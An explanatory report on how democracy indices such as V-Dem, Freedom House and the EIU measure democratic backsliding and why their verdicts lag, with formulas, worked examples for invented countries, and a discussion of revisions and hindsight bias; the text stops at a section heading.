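# How Late Democracy Indices and Experts Recognize Democratic Backsliding

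## What democracy indices are and what counts as a late verdict

Democratic backsliding is a gradual weakening of democratic institutions, usually led by an elected government. Most of the numbers the public hears about it come from democracy indices. These are yearly ratings in which an organisation scores each country on how democratic or free it is, based largely on specialists' judgement, and puts it in a category such as "electoral democracy" or "Not Free". Ratings that describe a decline often appear well after it began, sometimes many years later. Measuring that delay requires deciding when the decline began and which published statement counts as recognising it.

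Backsliding is harder to record than a coup. A coup has a date, so the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research organisation, can keep its record of coups since 1946 as a list of events. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) reports clear agreement among scholars that backsliding happens slowly and piecemeal. The executive usually drives it, through laws or decrees that weaken the other branches of government, curbs on the media, or the removal of limits on re-election. Most of these steps are legal, and many seem acceptable on their own, since healthy democracies also reform their courts and rewrite their election laws. Deciding when the steps add up to backsliding therefore requires judgment.

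Scholars also disagree about what to count as backsliding. According to Baron and colleagues, some count hostile rhetoric and broken norms, while others count only changes to institutions. Scholars have not settled whether a failed power grab is evidence of erosion. They also dispute whether an authoritarian regime can backslide. V-Dem, the largest of the index projects, avoids that dispute by using the word "autocratization" for any substantial move away from democracy, whatever kind of regime it starts from.

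The difference in speed shows up in V-Dem's data. Since 2000, only six one-year falls in V-Dem's main score have been larger than the United States' fall in 2025, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Five of the six, including two in Thailand, came with military coups, and the other, in Tunisia, came with a self-coup, in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. Other countries in the current wave of autocratization typically took about a decade to fall as far as the United States did in that year. In an annual index, a coup therefore appears as one large drop, while a decade of backsliding appears as ten small declines, any one of which could be noise.

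### The main indices

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and other country experts contribute to its data, which cover 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. For most questions, at least five experts rate each country and year, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and a statistical model combines their answers. Two of the resulting scores matter most for this report, and both run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) measures free elections and the freedoms they depend on, such as freedom of speech, association and the media. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive.

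A companion measure, Regimes of the World, uses the same data to sort countries into four categories. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they aren't free or fair enough for it to count as a democracy. An electoral democracy has sufficiently free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has working checks on the executive and equality before the law. For 2025, Nord and colleagues counted 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies. They also mark a grey zone of countries that measurement error could put on either side of a boundary. Thirteen of the electoral democracies might be autocracies and eight of the electoral autocracies might be democracies, so the total of 87 democracies could be as low as 74 or as high as 95.

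Freedom House, a nonprofit in Washington, publishes *Freedom in the World*, which covers 195 countries and 13 territories. According to Freedom House's *FAQ*, analysts answer 25 questions about each and award 0 to 4 points per question. A country or territory can earn up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, which add up to a score out of 100. Its status (Free, Partly Free or Not Free) depends on the two subtotals, weighted equally.

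Some countries rated "Partly Free" still count as democracies. Freedom House judges this with a separate designation, "electoral democracy", which requires at least 7 of the 12 points for elections, 20 points for political rights and 30 for civil liberties. Its archive gives each country's status for every edition since 1973, but the two subtotals only from 2003 and the 25 separate answers only from 2013. For the first years of Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela, which took office in 1999, researchers have only the status and an older pair of 1-to-7 ratings.

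Freedom House's *Nations in Transit*, which ran from 1996 to 2024, was a closer study of 29 countries from Central Europe to Central Asia. It matters here because it covered Hungary. Each country's score was the average of seven ratings between 1 and 7. *Nations in Transit Methodology* (Freedom House, 2024) classifies a country scoring above 5 as a consolidated democracy, above 4 as a semi-consolidated democracy and above 3 as a "transitional or hybrid regime", with two authoritarian categories below that. The best score was 7 in the 2024 edition but 1 in the 2017 edition (Agenda.ge, 2017), so a high score in an older edition can mean less democracy.

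The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a sister business of *The Economist*, rates 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10 on elections, government, participation, political culture and civil liberties. It relies on one or two experts per country, plus some opinion surveys, according to Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022). Scores of 8, 6 and 4 separate its four categories, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026).

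Polity is now mostly a historical record. Researchers at the Center for Systemic Peace scored countries of more than 500,000 people from −10 to +10. *The Polity Project* classifies countries scoring +6 or above as democracies, those scoring −6 or below as autocracies, and those in between as "anocracies", or mixed regimes. The regular data stop in 2018. American government funding ended on 29 February 2020, and the Center has since published only occasional notes on the United States.

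| Index | Producer | Scale | Categories, most democratic first | Latest year described | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | V-Dem Institute | 0 to 1 | Liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy, closed autocracy | 2025 | March 2026 |
| Freedom in the World | Freedom House | 0 to 100 | Free, Partly Free, Not Free | 2025 | March 2026 |
| Nations in Transit | Freedom House | 1 to 7 | Five, from consolidated democracy to consolidated authoritarian regime | 2023 | 2024 (last edition) |
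| Democracy Index | EIU | 0 to 10 | Full democracy, flawed democracy, hybrid regime, authoritarian regime | 2025 | April 2026 |
| Polity | Center for Systemic Peace | −10 to +10 | Democracy, anocracy, autocracy | 2018 | No regular updates |

### Two kinds of verdict and two kinds of year

A trend verdict is a statement that a country is declining, and a regime verdict is a statement of the category it now belongs to. V-Dem publishes both for every country. It counts a country as declining once small yearly falls in its EDI add up to more than a set amount.

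A country's regime type and its direction of change can seem to contradict each other. For 2025, Nord and colleagues list Italy as a liberal democracy, though near the lower boundary of that category, and also as autocratizing. They list Russia as an electoral autocracy but no longer as autocratizing, because its decline has already produced a stable autocracy.

Ratings of the United States for 2025 show that the verdict can depend on whether a lower score or a change of category counts. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* reports that V-Dem's LDI fell from 0.75 to 0.57, the Freedom House score from 84 to 81 and the EIU score from 7.85 to 7.65. Only V-Dem changed the country's category, from liberal to electoral democracy. Freedom House still rated it Free, and EIU still rated it a flawed democracy, as it had since 2016. Indices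 do not always agree on trends either. EIU (2026) found that eight years of global decline ended in 2025, while Freedom House counted 2025 as the twentieth consecutive year of decline.

A verdict can be dated by the year it describes or the year it was published, and confusing the two creates a one-year error, which is large when the whole delay may be only a few years. *Freedom in the World 2026* and V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* both describe 2025 but use the year of publication in their titles. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* also describes 2025 and came out in 2026, but its title uses the year described. Freedom House's FAQ gives the start of its series as 1972, the first year covered, in one place and 1973 in another. A news story by Clare Nuttall dates Hungary's downgrade to a hybrid regime to 2019, the year Freedom House was describing, although readers learned of it in 2020.

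### Recognition lag and its three parts

Recognition lag is the time between the start of a decline and the first published verdict that it is happening, or that the country is no longer a democracy. With *S* for the chosen starting date and *P* for the date of publication:

*lag = P − S*

Publication is the right end point because nobody can act on a rating before it is published. For the same reason, back-dating a finding does not make the verdict earlier. When a country meets V-Dem's rule for autocratization, V-Dem dates the start of the decline to the year the change began in earnest, which may be several years earlier. That date helps in choosing *S*, but *P* remains the publication date.

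Two further dates divide the lag into parts. Let *R* be the end of the first year for which the country's rating is lower, and *C* the end of the first year for which the rating crosses the threshold for the verdict in question. Then:

*lag = (R − S) + (C − R) + (P − C)*

The first part, *R − S*, runs from the event to a changed rating. Raters may miss the event, think it minor, or wait to see how a new law works in practice. The producers' conventions can also lengthen the delay. Freedom House starts from the previous year's score and typically changes it only when an event during the year justifies a change, though it occasionally registers gradual shifts too (*Freedom in the World Research Methodology*, 2025). V-Dem averages scores over the days of the year, so an event late in the year barely affects that year's figure. If a score dropped from 0.80 to 0.60 on 1 December, the figure for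 that year would be about 0.78, and the full fall would appear only in the next year's figure.

The second part, *C − R*, is the time between the change in rating and the crossing of the threshold. Categories miss small changes that scores register, and a country that starts high can fall a long way without changing category. *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (Freedom House, 2026) records that the United States lost 12 points on Freedom House's scale over two decades, and the country was still rated Free at the end. Trend verdicts also have a second part, because V-Dem's rule requires a minimum total fall. Not all of this time is a failure of observation, since a damaged democracy may still be a democracy, and a regime verdict issued before the regime had changed would be wrong.

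The last part, *P − C*, is the wait from the end of the year described to publication, and it is short. Freedom House released its report on 2024 on 26 February 2025, 57 days after the year ended. EIU's report on 2025 came out 97 days after that year ended. Gaps in a series can lengthen the wait. Pew's table has EIU scores for 2006, 2008 and 2010 but none for the years between, and Freedom House produced no *Nations in Transit* report in 2019, only a file of score changes.

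An invented country shows how much the choices matter. A new government takes office on 1 May 2012. On 1 September 2013 it passes a law that lets it fill the constitutional court with loyalists, and on 1 March 2015 it takes over the public broadcaster. An index that scores countries from 0 to 1 publishes each year's scores on 1 March of the following year. The country gets 0.80 for both 2012 and 2013, then 0.76, 0.69, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48 for 2014 to 2018. The index's producers call a country "declining" once its score is more than 0.10 below its earlier level, and "no longer a democracy" once its score is below 0.50. The "declining" verdict therefore comes out on 1 March 2016, based on the 2015 score, and the "no longer a democracy" verdict on 1 March 2019, based on the 2018 score.

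| Starting date chosen | Lag to "declining" | Lag to "no longer a democracy" |
|---|---|---|
| Government takes office, May 2012 | 3 years 10 months | 6 years 10 months |
| Court law, September 2013 | 2 years 6 months | 5 years 6 months |
| Broadcaster takeover, March 2015 | 1 year | 4 years |

So a critic can truthfully report a delay of almost seven years, and a defender of the index can report a delay of one year. From the court law to the regime verdict, the first part of the lag is 1 year 4 months, the second 4 years and the third 2 months. Faster publication would hardly have helped, because most of the delay lies between the first lower score and the threshold, when the index already showed the decline but its producers had not yet named it.

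None of the three starting dates is correct. Counting from the election includes 16 months in which the government had done nothing wrong. Counting from the broadcaster takeover makes the index look quick because it ignores the court law, and *R − S* is negative because the rating had already fallen for 2014. The court law is the most defensible starting date, but choosing it depends on knowing in hindsight what the law was for.

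The calculation also assumes that the scores are the ones readers saw at the time. V-Dem's current data usually give different figures for past years than earlier releases did, and the V-Dem Institute warns against comparing absolute index values across releases. A fall in 2013 that is clear in the current data may have been slight or absent in the data published in 2014.

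## How expert ratings become scores and why later editions change them

V-Dem uses a statistical model to combine experts' answers to dozens of narrow questions into democracy scores. It reruns the model on the entire series every year, so the score for 2016 in today's file is a new estimate and may differ from the one published in 2017. At Freedom House, analysts and advisers agree on each year's scores in meetings, starting from the previous year's scores. Both procedures can delay the recording of a slow decline, and V-Dem's can also hide the delay afterwards because the new estimates replace the old ones.

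### From five answers to one score

In *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain the method with a question on political killings, which are killings by the state or its agents to eliminate political opponents. For each year, an expert rates a country's freedom from such killings on a scale of 0 to 4. A 0 means systematic killings that top leaders typically incite or approve, a 2 means occasional killings that they typically don't approve, and a 4 means none. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* by Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), each expert works alone and states her confidence in each rating on a scale of 1 to 100.

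The answers are ordered, but the distances between them aren't fixed. One expert may also answer "mostly respected" where another, with the same facts in mind, answers "somewhat respected". A plain average would treat this difference in strictness as a disagreement about the country.

V-Dem therefore uses an item response model, a tool from educational testing, where it yields estimates of pupils' ability and of the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. V-Dem uses it to estimate a country's true level of freedom from political killings in a given year, *z*, together with the rating habits of each expert. The assumption is that an expert perceives *z* with some error and reports the category into which her perception falls. Experts differ in the cut-off points between their categories and in the typical size of their errors, *σ*. The probability that an expert picks a particular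 category is

*P = Φ((upper cut-off − z) / σ) − Φ((lower cut-off − z) / σ)*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose that *z* is 0.7 and that expert A's cut-offs lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If she perceives the country correctly, she answers 3. Expert B has the same perception but answers 2, because each of his cut-offs is half a point higher. Once the model has estimated their cut-offs, it can treat the two answers as agreement. An expert's reliability depends on *σ*, the size of their typical error. With A's cut-offs, an expert with a *σ* of 0.5 has a 60 per cent chance of answering 3, while one with a *σ* of 2 has only a 20 per cent chance. The less reliable expert's answers carry little information about the country, so the model gives them less weight.

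Coppedge and colleagues note that under this weighting, an expert who diverges from the rest is unlikely to move the result much, especially if she diverges consistently. This protects the score from careless raters, but the first expert to recognise a decline also can't lower the score much on her own.

The 0-to-4 scale adds some delay too. An expert who notices a slight worsening that doesn't cross her next cut-off keeps the same answer. V-Dem treats any period in which no expert changes an answer as a single observation, so the estimate stays flat throughout. Because cut-offs differ between experts, a slow decline may first appear as a series of experts moving down a category, one after another.

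The model does not tie a score to the previous year's score. Pemstein and colleagues tried versions that did, but abandoned them because Germany's high post-war scores raised the estimates for the years of the Holocaust, which every expert had put in the lowest category. Experts may still link one year to the next, because they see their earlier ratings at every update and the web form lets them drag a single answer across many years.

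### Linking countries and stating the uncertainty

Most experts rate only one country, so their answers alone cannot show whether Brazil's experts are stricter than Norway's. V-Dem has three sources of evidence on this. Between 600 and 700 "bridge" experts have rated at least one additional country over a long period. About 350 "lateral" experts have rated several countries for a short period, usually only 2012. Many experts also rate vignettes, which are short, undated descriptions of unnamed imaginary countries. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so differences in their answers help show how their cut-offs differ.

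V-Dem first used vignettes in its 2015–2016 round, with 599 experts from 94 countries, and later extended them to nearly all its expert questions. Pemstein and colleagues still consider the links between countries too sparse to rule out comparability problems. Comparisons within one country over time are more reliable, because mostly the same people rate the different years.

Where there are few links, the result depends more on the model's starting estimate, which is the experts' average answer weighted by their stated confidence. If a neutral starting estimate is used instead, the model can produce a decline that no expert reported. Pemstein and colleagues show that this version lowered the Netherlands' score for freedom from political killings in 2013–2014, the only period in which all its raters agreed that there were no such killings.

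For each country and year, the model produces 1,800 simulated values. V-Dem publishes the median as the score, along with an interval that contains 68 per cent of the probability, so even if the model is right, the true value has about a one-in-three chance of lying outside the interval. In its release statement for version 16, V-Dem gives the United States an LDI of 0.57 for 2025, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.62. The score fell by 0.18 that year. Elsewhere a fall of that size typically takes a decade, which works out to less than 0.02 a year, far too small to stand out against such an interval.

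Pemstein and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that if the 68 per cent intervals for two years don't overlap, a reader can be reasonably confident that something changed. They prefer to calculate the probability of change directly from the simulated values, which V-Dem also publishes.

The intervals widen when experts are few or disagree, but not when all the experts make the same mistake, because the model mostly treats their errors as random after adjusting for their cut-offs. If all five experts mistake a law on the constitutional court for an ordinary reform, their agreement makes the score look more certain than it should.

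### From scores to regime categories

V-Dem combines related questions into components and the components into indices. According to Coppedge and colleagues, the EDI has five components: elected officials (*O*), clean elections (*E*), freedom of association (*A*), suffrage (*S*), and freedom of expression and alternative sources of information (*X*). Each runs from 0 to 1.

*EDI = ½ (O × E × A × S × X) + ½ (O/8 + E/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)*

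In the first half of the formula, one weak component lowers the whole product, while in the second half, strong components can make up for weak ones. Scholars have argued for both principles, and V-Dem gives them equal weight.

The LDI combines the EDI with a liberal component, *L*:

*LDI = 0.25 P + 0.25 L + 0.5 (P × L)*

Here *P* is the EDI raised to the power of 1.585. V-Dem chose that exponent so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component gets an LDI of 0.5.

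These formulas affect which kinds of backsliding show up first. For example, a government might capture the courts but leave elections and the press alone. If its liberal component falls from 0.90 to 0.60 while its EDI stays at 0.80, its LDI drops from 0.72 to 0.54. But V-Dem bases its trend classification on the EDI, so the loss does not affect that classification until the captured courts begin to affect elections, parties or the media.

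Scores can also lag because experts rate election-specific questions only in years with an election. The American scores for 2025, for example, still use ratings of the 2024 election. V-Dem acknowledges in its release statement that this limits how far the EDI can fall between elections.

V-Dem's documents also differ on what a yearly score represents. Pemstein and colleagues describe it as the average over the days of the year, while the release statement describes it as the situation on 31 December.

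Regimes of the World counts a country as a democracy if it scores above 2 on the 0-to-4 scale for both free and fair elections and multiparty competition, and if its EDI exceeds 0.5. A liberal democracy must also score above 3 on access to justice and on transparent, predictable law enforcement, and above 0.8 on the liberal component. A country that fails any of the first three tests counts as an autocracy, but two of those tests depend on ratings that experts update only at elections, so its classification may not change until the next one.

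The grey zones come from the uncertainty intervals. A closed autocracy falls in the grey zone if the intervals for its election indicators overlap the level of electoral autocracies, according to the V-Dem definitions that QoG, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, republishes in *Regimes of the world with ambiguous cases*. The border between electoral and liberal democracy works the same way, but with the intervals for access to justice, law enforcement and the liberal component, according to the University of Bremen's *Regimes of the world index (10 categories)*.

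Suppose a country passes both election tests and has an EDI of 0.48, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.53. V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy but marks it as a possible democracy. If the next edition raises the estimate for the same year to 0.51, V-Dem reclassifies the country as an electoral democracy for that year, even though the events of that year are the same and each estimate falls within the other's interval.

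### How Freedom House changes a score

Freedom House uses no statistical model. On one of its 25 questions, whether the opposition has a realistic chance of gaining support or power through elections, an analyst proposes a score from 0 to 4 and defends it at a regional review meeting with advisers and staff. The final score is a consensus, though the staff have the last word. For the edition covering 2025, Freedom House (2026) had 134 analysts and 28 advisers for 208 countries and territories.

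Freedom House typically changes a score only in response to an event that year. The same wording already appears in *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016), with the same exception that scores "occasionally" register gradual change without a notable event. In its FAQ, Freedom House presents the link to events as a safeguard against political bias, since analysts must base each proposed change on something that happened that year and that credible sources typically confirm. The safeguard is sensible, but it works better for coups and crackdowns than for slow decline.

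Suppose a country has 3 points on the question about the opposition's chances. Over four years, the government moves its advertising to friendly newspapers, allies of the ruling party buy two television stations, and tax inspectors visit the opposition's donors more often. No event in any single year clearly warrants a lower score, so each edition starts again from 3. An analyst who first assessed the country in the fourth year might give it 2. When an obvious event occurs, such as the closure of a newspaper, the score drops, and the series shows a five-year decline as if it had happened in one year. It is hard to estimate how often this happens, because Freedom House does not define "occasionally."

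Freedom House also considers both law and practice when it scores a country, but puts more emphasis on practice. A law that allows a government to pack a court may lower the country's score only slightly until the government uses it.

Converting scores into a status adds to the second part of the lag, the time between a lower score and a new category. Freedom House converts the subtotals for political rights and civil liberties into ratings from 1 (best) to 7, and the average of the two ratings determines the status. It presented the ratings separately until the 2020 edition, and the formula has not changed since. A country is Free if its average is 2.5 or better. Since 30 points for political rights give a rating of 2 and 35 for civil liberties give a 3, a country can be Free with 65 points out of 100.

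The "electoral democracy" designation has required at least 30 points for civil liberties only since the 2018 edition, so a country that lost the designation in that edition may have lost it because of the new rule.

A V-Dem expert who realises in 2020 that a decline began in 2014 can lower her ratings for 2014. Freedom House's published procedure does not include revising past scores, so a decline it recognised late still appears late in its series. The series is therefore less accurate about when a country declined than a revised one would be, but it shows more accurately when Freedom House recognised the decline.

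### Why V-Dem's score for a past year changes

V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) gives four reasons scores differ between versions: experts rate a new year, some correct their earlier ratings, new experts replace those who leave, and V-Dem adds countries and extends its series. The model estimates all countries and experts together, so a country's score for a past year can change even if none of its experts changed a rating.

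Expert replacement deserves the most attention. About 2,000 experts took part in the first round of data collection, and the total has since passed 5,000, so most joined later. Experts recruited after 2013 rate a country from 2005 onwards. Someone who joined in 2022 therefore rated 2010 for the first time already knowing what happened over the next decade.

V-Dem tries to keep new and old experts' ratings comparable. For earlier recruits, it adjusts the model's starting estimate by the average difference between their ratings and the original experts' ratings for the years both groups rated. More recent recruits also rate five widely spaced years (1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 for most countries) to give them a sense of the full range. These steps help if a new expert is generally strict, but do little if the expert is harsh only on the years just before a breakdown, because averaging over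 all the shared years dilutes a bias in two or three of them.

The make-up of a panel also matters because experts from the country itself tend to judge it more harshly. This was the only consistent pattern Coppedge and colleagues found when they tested whether experts' personal characteristics predict their ratings. Panel size matters too, because one expert who changes her mind has more influence on a panel of four than on a panel of six.

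V-Dem also changes the model. Up to version 10, a change in an expert's stated confidence could start a new observation even if her rating stayed the same. Pemstein and colleagues dropped this rule because it made the estimates jumpy. Other changes correct mistakes. In March 2021, V-Dem released version 11 with an error in how it combined daily data into yearly data. The corrected version 11.1, released the same month, changed the regime classifications of 24 country-years, according to V-Dem's dataset archive.

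### How to compare editions

The archive lets researchers recover what readers saw at the time. It lists versions 5 (January 2016) to 16 (March 2026), and external archives hold versions 1 to 7. Most downloads include that version's codebook and a file describing what was new, which show whether a question or formula has changed.

For some years, no edition from the time exists. V-Dem collected its first full set of data, covering 1900 to 2012, between March 2012 and autumn 2013. Its March 2015 update covered 54 countries and its March 2016 update covered 76. V-Dem did not update all its countries until spring 2017, so a country left out of both partial updates had its scores for 2013 to 2016 released together that year.

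When two editions exist, it is safest to compare the *changes* each one shows, because absolute scores can shift for reasons that affect a country's whole series. The figures below are for an invented country.

| Edition | EDI for 2010 | EDI for 2016 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 (2017) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Version 16 (2026) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

In version 16, the 2016 score is 0.10 lower than in version 7 and the 2010 score is 0.04 lower, so the decline between those years is 0.06 larger. If a trend verdict requires a fall of more than 0.10, the country meets the requirement by 2016 in version 16 but not in version 7. A researcher who used only version 16 would wrongly conclude that V-Dem had given that verdict in 2017.

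The country's rank and uncertainty intervals in each edition are also worth checking. If the two editions still disagree, V-Dem's files of individual ratings can help show whether returning experts changed their answers, new experts lowered the average, or the model produced the difference.

### How much hindsight is in the data

Three tests bear on how much later knowledge has changed the ratings of earlier years. Weidmann (2024), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, studied availability bias, the tendency to judge by what comes most easily to mind. V-Dem records when each expert entered each rating, so Weidmann could test whether dramatic events in the country just before that date affected ratings of past years. Such events had a small but visible effect, mainly on questions directly related to them. This is reassuring about sudden shocks, but it leaves open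 whether experts gradually reinterpret a court reform from ten years ago as they learn what the government did with it.

*Hindsight bias in expert surveys* addresses that problem more directly. It compares V-Dem experts' ratings of the periods before major democratic crises with ratings of a control group. Experts disagreed significantly more about the pre-crisis periods but were about as confident in their answers, so their stated confidence does not help the model identify the doubtful ratings. One possible explanation for the disagreement is hindsight, with some experts but not others rating the earlier years lower because they know a crisis followed. But the years before a breakdown may also be harder to judge, in which case experts would have disagreed at the time too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need ratings of the same years made before and after the crisis.

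V-Dem researchers ran the third test to answer the charge that experts have become too pessimistic. They compared individual ratings in version 5, from 2016, with those in version 13, from 2023, for 20 questions that feed into the EDI. Experts had changed fewer than 4 per cent of their ratings on each question. The average change across all ratings, including those left unchanged, was statistically indistinguishable from zero on every question and for every year from 1900 to 2012, the last year in version 5.

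A second comparison, between version 9 (2019) and version 13, covered ratings for years up to 2019 on 45 questions behind the EDI and the liberal component. Experts had changed fewer than 1.4 per cent of these ratings. Among the changed ratings, revisions for years after 2000 trended significantly downward on eleven questions and upward on more than eleven. On eight of the eleven, the downward revisions started with years in the 1980s or earlier, which doesn't fit the idea that experts had become more critical only of the recent past.

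This is good evidence that V-Dem's experts have not revised their ratings of recent years on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about any single country, because the percentages cover most of the world over more than a century, and a marked downward revision for one backsliding country would hardly affect a global average. The researchers also point out that experts may leave old ratings alone because changing them takes effort and means admitting a mistake. The test also counts only changes that experts make to their own earlier answers. If an expert recruited in 2022 gives 2010 a low rating, the test misses it, even though the rating enters the score.

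V-Dem's quality control would probably not catch mild hindsight either. It flags experts who make large, systematic changes to their ratings for past years, but the team strongly presumes that ratings are plausible. The team examines fewer than 1 per cent of the 1,200 to 1,700 experts active in each update, and in more than ten years it has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen experts.

How much of a decline readers could see at the time therefore depends on when it happened. They could see nothing in V-Dem's data before 2012, because V-Dem had not yet begun collecting it. For 2013 to 2016, the answer depends on whether the country was in the partial updates. Since 2017, readers have probably been able to see the direction of most substantial declines within months of the end of each year. The size is less certain, because no published test separates the effect of new experts and model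 changes from that of real events. Even a small revision to the size can change when a country appears to cross a threshold. If its score falls by 0.02 a year, a later edition that makes the fall 0.04 larger can move the crossing two years earlier.

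## How V-Dem dates the start of a decline

V-Dem uses a fixed rule, called Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT), to decide which countries are autocratizing and since when. A country qualifies once small yearly falls in its Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) add up to at least 0.10, and V-Dem then dates the decline from the first of those falls. A slow decline therefore continues for several years before V-Dem classifies the country as autocratizing, and the editions published in those years do not report the start date that V-Dem later assigns.

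### The rule

*Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020) defines two thresholds. A fall of at least 0.01 in a country's score in a single year opens a "potential" episode of autocratization. If the total fall reaches 0.10, the episode becomes "manifest" and V-Dem counts it. V-Dem treats smaller total falls as fluctuation. The episode's start year is the year of the first fall, even if the total reaches 0.10 only years later. V-Dem uses the same thresholds for rises to identify democratization, and Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2024) found 680 episodes of the two kinds combined between 1900 and 2019.

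An episode ends if the score rises by 0.03 in one year, if it rises gradually by 0.10 within five years, or if five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01. It also ends if an autocracy becomes a democracy. Edgell and colleagues chose five years because that is a typical electoral cycle, and they warn that a different period could change the list of episodes considerably.

V-Dem also back-dates the end of a decline to the last year with a fall of at least 0.01. It counts a pause as an ending only after five years, and the country stays on the list of autocratizing countries until then. Nord and colleagues still list Greece, although its decline seems to have paused for two years. The Comoros last declined in 2020 but left the list only in the 2026 edition.

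The V-Dem Institute's code for applying the rule, *Get episodes of regime transformation (ERT)*, uses only the EDI's point estimates, not its uncertainty intervals. Nord and colleagues describe the ERT as taking measurement uncertainty into account, but it does so through the size of the thresholds. The required fall in the EDI is therefore the same regardless of how many experts rated a country or how much they agreed.

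The ERT also has its own test for the end of a democracy, which can date the end later than the Regimes of the World classification does. When a country drops from democracy to electoral autocracy in that classification, Edgell and colleagues still treat it as a democracy until it has held a national election as an autocracy or stayed one for five years. They do this to guard against noise near the boundary. A drop to closed autocracy counts immediately.

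### A slow decline and a fast one

Suppose two hypothetical countries both have an EDI of 0.80 for 2018. One country's score falls by 0.03 a year, while the other's falls by 0.20 in 2019 and then stays the same. V-Dem publishes each year's scores the following March.

| Year described | Published | Slow country | Total fall | Fast country | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | March 2019 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | – |
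| 2019 | March 2020 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2020 | March 2021 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2021 | March 2022 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2022 | March 2023 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The fast country qualifies in March 2020, on its first year's data, and the slow one in March 2023, on its fourth year's data. V-Dem dates both declines to 2019. If both governments began eroding democracy on 1 January 2019, the lag is 1 year 2 months for the fast country and 4 years 2 months for the slow one.

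But the fast country had already lost 0.20 by the time its verdict came out, compared with 0.12 for the slow country. A short lag helps little if most of the damage happens in the first year. Three editions had shown the slow country's scores falling before its verdict, so its citizens could in principle have acted earlier.

For a steady yearly fall *d*, the number of years of data that V-Dem needs is

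*n = 0.10 / d, rounded up*

A decline of 0.05 a year is therefore identified after two years, one of 0.02 after five, and one of 0.01 after ten. A steady decline of less than 0.01 a year is never identified. A country losing 0.009 a year would fall by 0.18 over twenty years without an episode ever starting.

Real scores do not fall steadily, and interruptions can matter more than the average speed of decline. Suppose the slow country's score falls by 0.03 in each of three years, rises by 0.03 in the fourth and then resumes its decline. The rise ends the potential episode after a fall of 0.09, just short of the threshold, and the count restarts from zero. V-Dem would identify the decline only with the eighth year's data, when the country has lost 0.18 overall, and would date it from the fifth year. One slightly generous score, perhaps only noise, would double the wait and leave the first four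 years out of the recorded episode.

If a country's score falls by 0.07 over two years, stays level for four and then falls by 0.04, V-Dem treats the whole period as one episode. It identifies the episode in the seventh year and dates its start to the first.

### Why V-Dem accepts the delay

The start of a typical modern decline looks like noise. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report* (2025) acknowledges that it isn't easy to tell at first which small declines will turn into real autocratization. The uncertainty shrinks as the declines accumulate. V-Dem uses high thresholds to avoid naming a country as autocratizing because of measurement error alone.

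V-Dem classifies 179 countries. If a more sensitive rule wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them as autocratizing each year, every edition would contain about nine false positives, nearly as many as the ten new autocratizers V-Dem announced in 2026.

The V-Dem Institute (2024) counted 42 autocratizing countries in 2023 and another 25 with potential episodes, which had not yet reached the threshold. Over the next two editions, 20 countries joined the list. Two of them had already been on it in 2024, and four had their first fall only after 2023, according to V-Dem's later dating. So at most 14 of the 25 potential cases had joined the list two years later. Some of the other 11 or more may still join, but a good number were probably never in lasting decline. V-Dem also publishes a Watchlist to warn readers about countries close to the threshold without counting them as autocratizing.

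The ERT can identify a decline sooner than the method V-Dem used before 2024, which compared a country's LDI with its LDI ten years earlier. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report* (2022), a country counted as autocratizing if its score had dropped by more than 0.05 and the two uncertainty intervals did not overlap. This comparison can miss a decline that follows an improvement within the same decade. Armenia improved in 2018 and 2019 and has declined since 2020, but in 2024 it was still well above its 2014 level. The ERT lists it as autocratizing, whereas the old rule would have classified it as democratizing.

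Georgia is a worse example, because the 2022 edition named it as one of only 15 democratizing countries, and V-Dem now dates the first fall of its decline to 2017. The ERT was late too. Georgia joined the list of autocratizers only in the 2025 edition, after its largest one-year fall since independence, which also made it an electoral autocracy. Readers of V-Dem's reports therefore learned that Georgia was declining at the same time as they learned that it was no longer a democracy.

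In other cases the old rule would have detected a decline sooner, partly because it used the LDI instead of the EDI. The V-Dem Institute noted in its 2025 report that the United States had a substantial and statistically significant decline in its LDI by the end of 2024, but that its EDI decline was still below the ERT threshold. V-Dem added the country to the list a year later, though some scholars dispute that decision.

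The thresholds are conventions. The V-Dem Institute's free software package, *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*, lets users change each one and see which episodes appear or disappear.

### How long ten countries waited

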